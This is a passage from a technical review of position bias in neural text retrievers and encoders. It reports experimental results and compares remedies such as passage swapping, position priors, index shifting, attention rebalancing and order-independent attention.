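A share of 100% means that only the current place matters, and 0% means that it makes no difference on average. The share doesn't measure how large the variation is, so the table also gives the gap between the best and worst place, in points of nDCG@10 on a scale of 100. The Qwen3 results use 3,000 questions because that model takes longer to run.

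| Evidence in training | ModernBERT-base, share | ModernBERT-base, gap | Qwen3, share | Qwen3, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 82.7% | 37.7 | 66.8% | 20.8 |
| Middle | 92.0% | 24.8 | 97.3% | 17.3 |
| End | 92.0% | 32.2 | 97.9% | 25.8 |
| Balanced | 0.1% | 0.7 | 2.1% | 0.9 |

The retrievers had mostly learned to favour a position in the document. Qwen3 trained on beginnings had also learned something about the kind of text that opens an article, since the part of the article where the text originally appeared accounts for 28.2% of the variation.

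The gaps for the balanced versions, under one point, are also better evidence than a low PSI on SQuAD-PosQ, because the SQuAD bins contain different questions, some of which may be harder than others. The rearranged documents test the same question with the same evidence in all three places.

Language models wrote all the training questions, so a retriever might instead have picked up quirks of their style. To test this, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 only on English, then evaluated it on 66,639 Korean questions written by people. The version trained on beginnings scored 0.639 on the earliest answers and 0.300 on the latest. The version trained on ends scored 0.351 on the earliest and 0.604 on the latest, with a peak of 0.667 in the fourth of six bins. The balanced version had a PSI of 0.167, compared with 0.438 to 0.530 for the skewed ones. Because the preference carried over to Korean,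 English phrasing can't explain it.

Changing the pooling method made little difference to the direction of the bias. Yu and colleagues trained ModernBERT-base as a retriever with four kinds of pooling: the [CLS] vector, the last token's vector, the average of all token vectors, and the largest value in each dimension. Average accuracy changed, but with each method the retriever favoured the position where the evidence had appeared in training. They ran this comparison on only one encoder, so pooling could have a stronger effect in others.

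### A benchmark on which the biased model wins

Balanced training can look harmful on ordinary benchmarks. Yu and colleagues tested all 32 retrievers on SciFact, HotpotQA and FEVER, three collections from BEIR. Most of the evidence in HotpotQA and FEVER comes near the beginning of the document, while in SciFact it is spread more widely. The table gives nDCG@10, averaged over the eight models.

| Collection | Beginning | Middle | End | Balanced |
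|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.340 | 0.393 |
| HotpotQA | 0.338 | 0.192 | 0.165 | 0.284 |
| FEVER | 0.491 | 0.164 | 0.156 | 0.357 |
| Average | 0.393 | 0.241 | 0.220 | 0.345 |

The retrievers trained on beginnings have the best average score, 0.048 above that of the balanced retrievers. This lead comes from the two collections where the evidence appears early, but the balanced retrievers do better on SciFact.

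The advantage may have another cause besides early evidence. Claims in FEVER could resemble the questions that the language model wrote about openings. If so, the retrievers trained on beginnings would benefit from familiar content as well as familiar positions. Rearranging the FEVER documents would separate the two effects.

A retriever's position bias also carries over to systems that use the retriever. Yu and colleagues had a language model answer SQuAD questions from the single passage that Qwen3 ranked first. With the retriever trained on beginnings, the answers' F1 was 52.3 when the evidence was in the first 100 characters and 28.9 when it came after character 500. With the balanced retriever, F1 was 47.5 and 45.4. The passages and the answering model were the same, so the difference came from retrieval.

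### What remains after balanced training

If learned position vectors themselves add to the bias, the effect should show after balanced training, when the data no longer favour any part of a document. BERT and Longformer do have the highest PSI in the balanced-training column, at 0.136 and 0.143. The two ModernBERTs, the only encoders with rotary encoding, are at 0.088 and 0.082.

That gap of about 0.05 is probably larger than chance would produce. Yu and colleagues repeated the balanced run three times with newly drawn training sets, and the PSI averaged 0.085 for ModernBERT-base (standard deviation 0.006) and 0.088 for Qwen3 (standard deviation 0.018). They didn't repeat the runs for BERT or Longformer.

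Results from other models weaken the case that learned position vectors cause the bias. GPT-2 also has learned vectors, but its PSI was 0.080. TinyLlama-NoPE has no position vectors, and its PSI was 0.132, almost the same as BERT's. Across all eight models, PSI after balanced training averages 0.12 for those with learned vectors and 0.09 for those without. Switching from early to balanced evidence makes a larger difference, lowering the average PSI from 0.43 to 0.10.

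GPT-2's low PSI may partly reflect poor retrieval, because a retriever that does badly at every position also gets a low PSI. After balanced training, GPT-2's average nDCG@10 was only 0.283, compared with 0.487 for BERT.

After balanced training, BERT's fitted line rises slightly, by 0.006 per bin, so its remaining sensitivity isn't a preference for openings either. A straight line with that slope and an average score of 0.487 would have a PSI of only about 0.06, less than half of the measured 0.136. The rest comes from scores that deviate from the line, including the hump in the middle bins that zeroing the position vectors didn't remove.

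ModernBERT-base has a similar hump. Averaged over the repeated balanced runs, it scored 0.492 on the earliest answers, 0.538 in the fourth bin and 0.503 on the latest. BERT and ModernBERT use different position encodings, so the pattern they share most likely comes from the test. Questions in the middle bins may be easier, which would explain part of BERT's PSI, but not why BERT's PSI is higher than ModernBERT's.

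### Whether BERT's input limit cut off the evidence

BERT's limit of 512 tokens is roughly 2,000 characters of English. The training documents had up to 8,192 characters, and two of the five equal-sized length groups lie almost entirely above that limit. So some of the late evidence BERT was supposed to learn from must have been missing from its input.

By a rough estimate, BERT would have had no access to the evidence in about 30% of the examples in the training set with evidence at the end. The last third of a document lies completely beyond the limit if the document has more than about 3,000 characters. This applies to every document in the longest group and, if lengths are evenly distributed within each group, to about half of those in the next-longest group.

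In the balanced set, the same calculation gives about 13%, including some documents so long that BERT couldn't read the middle third either. Beginnings were therefore somewhat overrepresented among the examples whose evidence BERT could read, even though the full set was nominally balanced.

Truncation still doesn't explain why BERT and Longformer stayed the most sensitive. Longformer accepts about 4,000 tokens, enough for every training document, yet its PSI was slightly higher than BERT's. GPT-2 accepts about 1,000 tokens, so it lost late evidence in the longest group, yet its PSI was among the lowest. BERT's fitted line also tilts slightly towards late evidence, although the overrepresentation of beginnings should have tilted it towards early evidence.

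Truncation may matter more in the test with MS MARCO documents, which are much longer than SQuAD passages. After training with evidence at the end, the similarity BERT computed between document and query was highest when the evidence was at the sixth of ten places, while ModernBERT's was highest at the ninth or tenth. In many of these documents, truncation would have removed the last few places from BERT's input, so BERT probably favors the latest text it receives rather than the middle of the document.

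### The experiment that is still missing

Every comparison between encodings leaves something uncontrolled. Ben Amor and colleagues compared models with different pre-training. Wang and colleagues matched the extra pre-training but didn't measure position bias, and all their models started from weights that BERT had learned with its absolute position vectors. Yu and colleagues matched the fine-tuning data but used models that differ in pre-training, size and attention.

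In the missing experiment, researchers would pre-train several encoders from scratch on the same text, with the same number of layers and input lengths, varying only the position encoding (learned absolute, relative, rotary or ALiBi). Each encoder would accept at least 2,000 tokens, so that truncation couldn't remove any evidence. The researchers would then fine-tune all the encoders on balanced data and place the same evidence at different positions in documents of fixed length.

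Pre-training each encoder twice, once on full-length inputs and once mostly on short ones, would also test the undertraining explanation. The four explanations predict different results after balanced fine-tuning:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Position vectors distort what the model learns about words | More sensitivity with learned absolute vectors, even after full-length pre-training |
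| Late positions are poorly trained | Worse scores on late evidence with learned absolute vectors, but only after short pre-training inputs |
| The bias comes from the training data | Little sensitivity with any encoding |
| Attention and pooling produce the bias | A similar preference with every encoding, which changes with the pooling method |

The effect of the encoding may be small, so one run per encoder wouldn't be enough. If the PSI varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.018, as it did for Qwen3, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.015. A gap of 0.05, like the one between BERT and ModernBERT, would be unlikely to arise by chance. Pre-training the encoders again may add more variation than drawing new fine-tuning data does, in which case more runs would be needed.

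A smaller version would take much less work. Lequeu and colleagues have already trained small encoders of similar size with learned absolute, relative and rotary encodings, and the training sets of Yu and colleagues are public. Fine-tuning those encoders on the articles that fit into 512 tokens would give a first comparison, though it couldn't show what happens far into a long document, such as on page 40 of a contract.

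## How to remove positional shortcuts

Deleting BERT's position vectors would remove its position bias, but also its information about word order. BERT had an F1 of only 36 on SQuAD without position encoding, compared with 89 with its learned vectors. A useful remedy has to break the link between an answer's position and its correctness while preserving word order within sentences. Each remedy assumes a particular explanation of the bias.

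| What changes | Remedy | Training needed | Explanation it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts | Swap parts of a text, or balance the evidence | Fine-tuning | The bias comes from the data |
| Loss | Add a prior for the answer's position | Fine-tuning | The bias comes from the data |
| Position numbers | Shift or spread the indices | Fine-tuning or pre-training | Late vectors are undertrained, or words are tied to certain vectors |
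| Attention from the pooling token | Even it out over the text | None | Attention and pooling produce the bias |
| Outputs at weak positions | Match them to outputs at strong ones | A short extra round | None, but the model must do well somewhere |
| Attention between documents | Make it independent of their order | None | Attention produces the bias |

### Swapping the parts of a text

Hofstätter and colleagues, who found that answers in MS MARCO cluster near the beginning of their passages, corrected the skew with a single cut. They split each passage at a random word and put the second part in front of the first:

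p̃ = [pᵣ … pₙ ; p₁ … pᵣ₋₁]

Here n is the number of words in the passage and r is a random number from 1 to n. A word at position a moves to position a − r + 1, wrapping around to the end of the passage if the result is below 1. Each word is equally likely to land in any of the n positions, so the answers end up evenly distributed wherever they were before. Unlike the balanced training sets of Yu and colleagues, this method doesn't require knowing where the evidence is. The labels stay valid because the passage as a whole still answers the query.

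The drawback is one break in the text. In a passage of n words, the cut splits an answer of m words with probability (m − 1)/n, which is about 7% for a five-word answer in a 60-word passage. Hofstätter and colleagues also tried cutting only between sentences, but many MS MARCO passages have no punctuation, so this didn't distribute the answers evenly.

They trained a reranker and a dense retriever, both with a six-layer version of BERT, and tested them on original and swapped passages. The table gives nDCG@10.

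| Model | Training passages | Original test | Swapped test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Original | 0.432 | 0.395 |
| Reranker | Swapped | 0.416 | 0.415 |
| Dense retriever | Original | 0.373 | 0.329 |
| Dense retriever | Swapped | 0.362 | 0.364 |

Training on swapped passages made both models about equally good on the two tests. It lowered their scores by between 0.01 and 0.02 on the original test, where a preference for openings helps.

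Some of the drop on swapped passages could come from the broken text rather than the new positions. SQuAD provides a rough control because its answers were already fairly evenly distributed. The same cut lowered the score of a reranker trained on intact SQuAD passages only from 0.908 to 0.902. Breaking the text therefore seems to do little harm, although differences are harder to see when scores are this close to the maximum.

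The swap also changed how a model represents individual words. Hofstätter and colleagues measured this in TK, a small transformer ranker that compares the query with each word's vector. They averaged S(0) − S(Δ) over all distances, where S(Δ) is the average similarity between two occurrences of the same word Δ positions apart. The result was 0.176 after training on the original MS MARCO and 0.021 after training on the swapped version. TK adds fixed position vectors to its word vectors before the first layer, and the swap didn't change that step. Most of the distortion therefore came from the training data, and adding position vectors alone was not enough to produce it.

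Swapping before truncating can cut the relevant passage from a long document. For example, if a document has 1,400 tokens and the encoder accepts 512, a short relevant passage stays within the limit only about 37% of the time. The other examples would teach the model that a document is relevant when the input contains no evidence. Truncating first avoids this, provided the evidence is in the part that remains.

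### Putting the position prior into the loss

Ko and colleagues left the training texts alone and changed the loss. While training BERT to find answers, they combined its predictions with a prior that depends only on position:

p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + g · log bᵢ)

Here pᵢ is BERT's probability that the answer starts at token i, bᵢ is the prior and g is a weight. Training uses p̂, but at test time the model uses only p. Because the prior already accounts for what position predicts, learning the same pattern does less to reduce BERT's training loss.

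For the training set in which every answer is in the first sentence, their formula sets log bᵢ to 1 in the first sentence and 0 elsewhere. These values are each sentence's share of the answers, although one would expect the logarithms of those shares. With g fixed at 1, the prior multiplies the odds of a first-sentence token over a later one by e, or about 2.7. F1 rose only from 37.48 to 42.24.

When the model learned the weight g during training, F1 reached 81.64. g averaged 7.42, which multiplies the odds by e⁷·⁴², or about 1,670. The size of g matters because training lowers each wrong token's score in proportion to its probability, which is how BERT learned to reject late positions. With the prior, that probability is p̂ᵢ.

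Suppose a paragraph has five sentences of 25 tokens and BERT starts with equal scores for all of them. Training pushes down the scores of the last four sentences with a total force equal to the probability that p̂ gives those sentences.

| Prior's effect on the odds | Total downward push on later sentences |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| × 2.7 | 0.60 |
| × 1,670 | 0.002 |

With the learned weight, later tokens contribute almost nothing to the loss, so BERT doesn't learn to reject them. Cutting each paragraph after its first sentence has a similar effect and gave a similar F1 of 81.18. The advantage of the prior is that BERT still reads the whole paragraph.

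The weight grows because a higher g always lowers the loss on this training set. The derivative of the loss with respect to g is the probability of the first sentence under p̂, minus 1, which is negative as long as any probability remains on later sentences.

These are BERT's F1 scores with the different remedies, all after training on first-sentence answers:

| Remedy | First-sentence answers | Later answers | All |
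|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| Randomised positions | 80.73 | 34.63 | 50.49 |
| Word-level prior, learned weight | 86.56 | 13.43 | 38.59 |
| Sentence-level prior, fixed weight | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
| Sentence-level prior, learned weight | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |

The word-level prior uses the share of answers that start at each word position. It hardly helps, because each share is small. If answers started equally often at each of 25 positions, each share would be 0.04, and even a weight of 7.42 would multiply a position's odds by only about 1.3.

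The learned weight adds a single linear layer and little training time. It also helped the other two models, raising XLNet from 45.27 to 79.16 and BiDAF from 27.92 to 62.84. On first-sentence answers, however, XLNet lost 5.2 points and BiDAF lost 6.1. The recovery was less complete on news. With training on first-sentence answers from NewsQA, the learned weight raised BERT's score from 27.99 to 44.50, still far below the 69.94 BERT reached with the full training set.

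On full training sets, the method made almost no difference. BERT's F1 on SQuAD went from 88.63 to 88.44, and the changes on NewsQA and NaturalQuestions were about half a point or less. SQuAD had little position bias to remove, so its result shows that the method does little harm in that case, but not that it would help with a moderate natural skew.

The method also requires labels that locate the answer and a model that scores individual positions. A dense retriever's contrastive loss compares whole documents, so it has no position scores to add the prior to.

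### Shifting and spreading the position numbers

*SHAPE* (2021) shifts the position indices of each training text by a random amount and uses no shift after training. Since only the input changes, the method adds almost no computation. It can shift even long texts because its fixed sinusoidal vectors are defined for any index, whereas BERT has learned vectors for only a limited number of positions. Random Padding applies the same idea of random shifts to question answering.

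*CAPE* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, 2021) also varies absolute positions during training, to get the better generalisation of relative encodings without their extra computation. Its models for translation, images and speech generalised better, but these results don't show whether a classifier or retriever would stop favouring the opening of a document.

Shifting every token's position by the same amount during training has no effect on a model with purely relative position encoding, because the distances between tokens stay the same. The shift has an effect only if some token, such as [CLS], keeps its original position.

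Random gaps between the indices do change the distances. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) draw a number between 1 and 2,048 for each token, sort the numbers, and use them as indices. A four-token text might get 12, 340, 411 and 1,207. They trained encoders on synthetic tasks, such as reversing a string, with at most 40 tokens and tested them on up to 500. Averaged over 15 tasks, the best encoding with random gaps was 12.0 points more accurate than the best one without.

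Random gaps helped learned vectors unevenly, raising their accuracy by less than 2.5 points on nine of the 15 tasks. On string reversal, learned vectors with random gaps reached only 52.9%, where guessing gives 50%, while a relative encoding with random gaps reached 95.1%. One likely reason is that learned vectors have no built-in relation to one another, so the model has to learn their order, such as that position 340 comes before position 411.

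None of these methods removes the information about which sentence comes first. Ko and colleagues, for example, randomised positions by drawing 384 of BERT's 512 and sorting them, so the 30th token gets an index of about 40, with a standard deviation of only 3.5. The first sentence still has low positions, which BERT can use to find the answer. This explains why F1 on later answers reached only 34.63. Changing the indices is a better remedy for undertrained vectors for late positions than for a shortcut that depends on order.

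### Moving and joining sentences in training

Ben Amor and colleagues tested one remedy that changes only the position numbers and another that also changes the surrounding text. The first, Random Position Shifting, keeps [CLS] at position 0 and starts a sentence of l tokens at a random position between l and 512 − l. A 15-token sentence can start at any position from 15 to 497, but never at position 1, where it normally starts.

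Context Perturbation joins several training sentences into one input of up to 512 tokens, with [SEP] between them. It repeats this with the sentences in different random orders, so each sentence appears at several positions and next to different neighbours.

They tested BERT on single sentences and on the tenth of ten identical copies. The table gives F1 for finding names.

| Training | CoNLL03, one copy | CoNLL03, tenth copy | OntoNotes, tenth copy |
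|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.66 | 88.35 | 81.76 |
| Random Position Shifting | 90.91 | 89.64 | 81.42 |
| Context Perturbation | 90.88 | 90.00 | 81.46 |

On CoNLL03, the two remedies raised F1 on the tenth copy by 1.3 and 1.7 points without lowering it on single sentences. Context Perturbation also raised the score on the tenth copy of tweets from 74.4 to 78.1. Both remedies take little compute, though joined inputs take longer to process than single sentences.

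Random Position Shifting reduced BERT's performance drop between the first and tenth copies from 2.3 to 1.3 points. It leaves the training sentences short, so this gain must come from the position numbers. Context Perturbation trains on joined sentences with [SEP] tokens between them, which closely resemble the repeated copies in this test, so some of its extra gain may come from practice with that format.

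Neither method helped on OntoNotes, although BERT lost about two points there too. Ben Amor and colleagues found that precision for person names even fell, and suggest that randomly changing the training batches may have harmed some classes.

### Evening out attention after training

When retraining isn't possible, a developer can change how a finished encoder distributes its attention. Schuhmacher and colleagues did this with mGTE, which takes its document vector from the start token `<s>`. They divide the text into blocks of 128 tokens, with `<s>` in a block of its own, and give each block the same total attention from `<s>`. If aⱼ is the original attention to token j in block B, and there are m blocks, the new weight is

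aⱼ′ = aⱼ / (m · Σₖ∈B aₖ)

Suppose three blocks receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the attention. After the adjustment, each block receives a third, but a word that had twice the weight of another word in the same block still has twice the weight. The method requires two passes through the encoder for each document and no training.

The researchers applied it to the last six of mGTE's 12 layers and repeated their test with three Wikipedia articles in every possible order. The table gives the average similarity between each article and the whole document.

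| Language | Attention | First article | Second article | Third article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Original | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| English | Evened out | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| German | Original | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| German | Evened out | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The similarity gap between the first and third German articles shrank from 0.51 to 0.09. Similarity rose for the later articles, so the method did more than make the first one harder to recognise.

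However, removing one bias can expose another. In documents with a German article followed by two English ones, evening out attention changed the similarities from 0.72, 0.69 and 0.66 to 0.62, 0.73 and 0.71. The advantage of coming first had been offsetting mGTE's bias toward English, and without that advantage the German article was represented worst.

Giving each block equal attention is also a crude form of fairness, since a page of legal notices gets as much as a page of findings. And if the last block contains only ten tokens but still receives a full share, each of them gets on average almost 13 times as much attention as a token in a full block.

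Schuhmacher and colleagues tested the method mainly on this one encoder and didn't measure how well a search finds the later articles. The method also acts only on the attention of the pooling token, so an encoder that averages all its token vectors would need a different version.

### Learning from the favoured position

A model that answers correctly when the evidence comes first can serve as its own teacher for other positions. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, applied this idea, which they call Pos2Distill, to decoders that answer a question from 20 documents. They put the document with the answer first and record the response R, then move that document to another place i and train the model to give R the same probabilities as before:

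L = KL( P(R | answer first) ‖ P′(R | answer at place i) )

KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first. P is the fixed original model, and P′ is the model being trained. Places where the two differ most get more weight. A second term keeps the model's behaviour unchanged when the answer comes first.

On NaturalQuestions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model originally answered 72.5% of questions correctly when the answer was in the first document and 60.7% when it was in the tenth. After further training, accuracy was between 70.5% and 73.3% at all five positions tested. The PSI fell from 0.16 to 0.04, and 250 training examples were enough for most of the gain.

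Accuracy can become more equal across positions partly because it falls at the favoured position. On another dataset, WebQ, the same model's accuracy when the answer came first fell from 82.7% to 70.3%, and its average accuracy barely changed, from 68.4% to 68.9%. Its PSI on WebQ still improved greatly.

Pos2Distill doesn't depend on what caused the bias, but it requires a position at which the model performs well. A version for encoders could move the evidence elsewhere in a document and train the model to match the vector it produced with the evidence at the favoured position. Pos2Distill's tests cover only decoders, so the benefit for retrievers is unknown.

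### Making the order of documents irrelevant

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* goes further and makes a decoder's output provably independent of the order of its documents. The method, PINE, changes attention in three steps:

1. It lets every document attend to every other document, while each token within a document still attends only to earlier ones.
2. It measures how much attention each document would pay to each of the others if position encoding were switched off.
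3. It assigns position numbers by this measure, so that the most relevant documents count as the nearest.

None of these steps uses the original order. If the vectors entering a layer don't depend on that order, the vectors leaving it don't either, and the same holds for every later layer.

PINE helped most when a model had to choose the better of two answers. On reasoning questions, it raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 78.9% to 87.6%. When the same model answered questions from retrieved documents, PINE was 1.2 points better than ordinary attention with ten documents and 2.0 points worse with 20. PINE took about twice as long as ordinary attention to process two answers and eight times as long to process 20 documents.

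The model also loses any information in the order of the documents. If a second report corrects the first, a model using PINE can't use their order to identify the current one. PINE also doesn't remove position bias within a document, because the words there stay in the same order. To use it on one long report, someone would have to decide which sections are interchangeable.

An encoder like BERT already attends in both directions, so restarting the position numbers in each section would be enough to make its [CLS] vector independent of section order. Moving a section would only reorder the input vectors, which doesn't affect [CLS]. But the fifth word of every section would have the same position vector, and BERT would lose the information about which words belong together. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* raises the same concern about an earlier method for decoders, which gives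 all documents the same positions and blocks attention between them. That method did worse than PINE.

Encoding each section separately avoids the confusion, but the encoder can no longer use context from other sections. The BERT ranker that did well on FarRelevant without fine-tuning works this way, scoring each chunk separately.

### Which remedy to try first

It is best to correct the training data first, because moving the evidence reversed BERT's bias, while changing the position numbers recovered a point or two in name tagging. A developer who knows where the evidence is can sample it evenly from all parts of the documents, which keeps the text intact. Otherwise, swapping parts of each text is an easy substitute. If question-answering data have a severe skew that the developer can't correct, the sentence-level prior with a learned weight is the stronger choice.

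The length of the training texts also matters, because swapping can't move an answer to position 400 if the longest text has 150 tokens. The best solution is to use longer training texts. If none are available, shifting the position indices at least trains the late vectors of a model with learned position embeddings. A relative encoding needs random gaps between the indices, because shifting them all equally doesn't change the distances between tokens.

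Changes to a finished model come next, or first if retraining is impossible. Evening out attention suits encoders that pool from a start token, and scoring chunks separately suits rankers whose evidence fits in one chunk. Before use, both methods should be tested on documents in which the evidence has been moved, because a correction that works for one language or type of document may overcorrect in another.

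A new position encoding is the last resort, because it usually means new pre-training. Examples are TUPE, which gives words and positions separate weights, and SeqPE, in which Li and colleagues replace the table of position vectors with a small network that can compute a vector for any index. These designs may be worthwhile for other reasons, such as accuracy or longer inputs, but a model with a new encoding can still learn a shortcut from skewed data.

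### When removing position does harm

Whether a less biased model is better depends on the documents it will process. Suppose a share s of queries have their answers distributed as in MS MARCO, while the rest have them evenly distributed. In Hofstätter and colleagues' results, training on swapped passages costs the reranker 0.016 on the first group and gains it 0.020 on the second. It therefore pays off if

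0.020 · (1 − s) > 0.016 · s

which holds as long as s is below about 56%. For the dense retriever, the limit is about 76%. In an archive where nearly all answers come early, the biased models would score slightly higher.

Swapping can also make a label wrong. If a court first rejects a claim and then allows it on appeal, a classifier needs the order of the rulings to predict the final outcome. Putting the second half of the judgment first removes that information but leaves the label unchanged.

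In question answering, a developer could keep position as a separate prior instead of letting the model learn it. After training BERT with Ko and colleagues' method, the developer could estimate the share of answers that occur in each part of the target documents, then add the logarithm of that share to the model's log-probability for each candidate answer in that part. Moving from news to contracts would then require only a new estimate of the prior. Ko and colleagues left the prior out at test time, so their scores don't show how much adding it would help.
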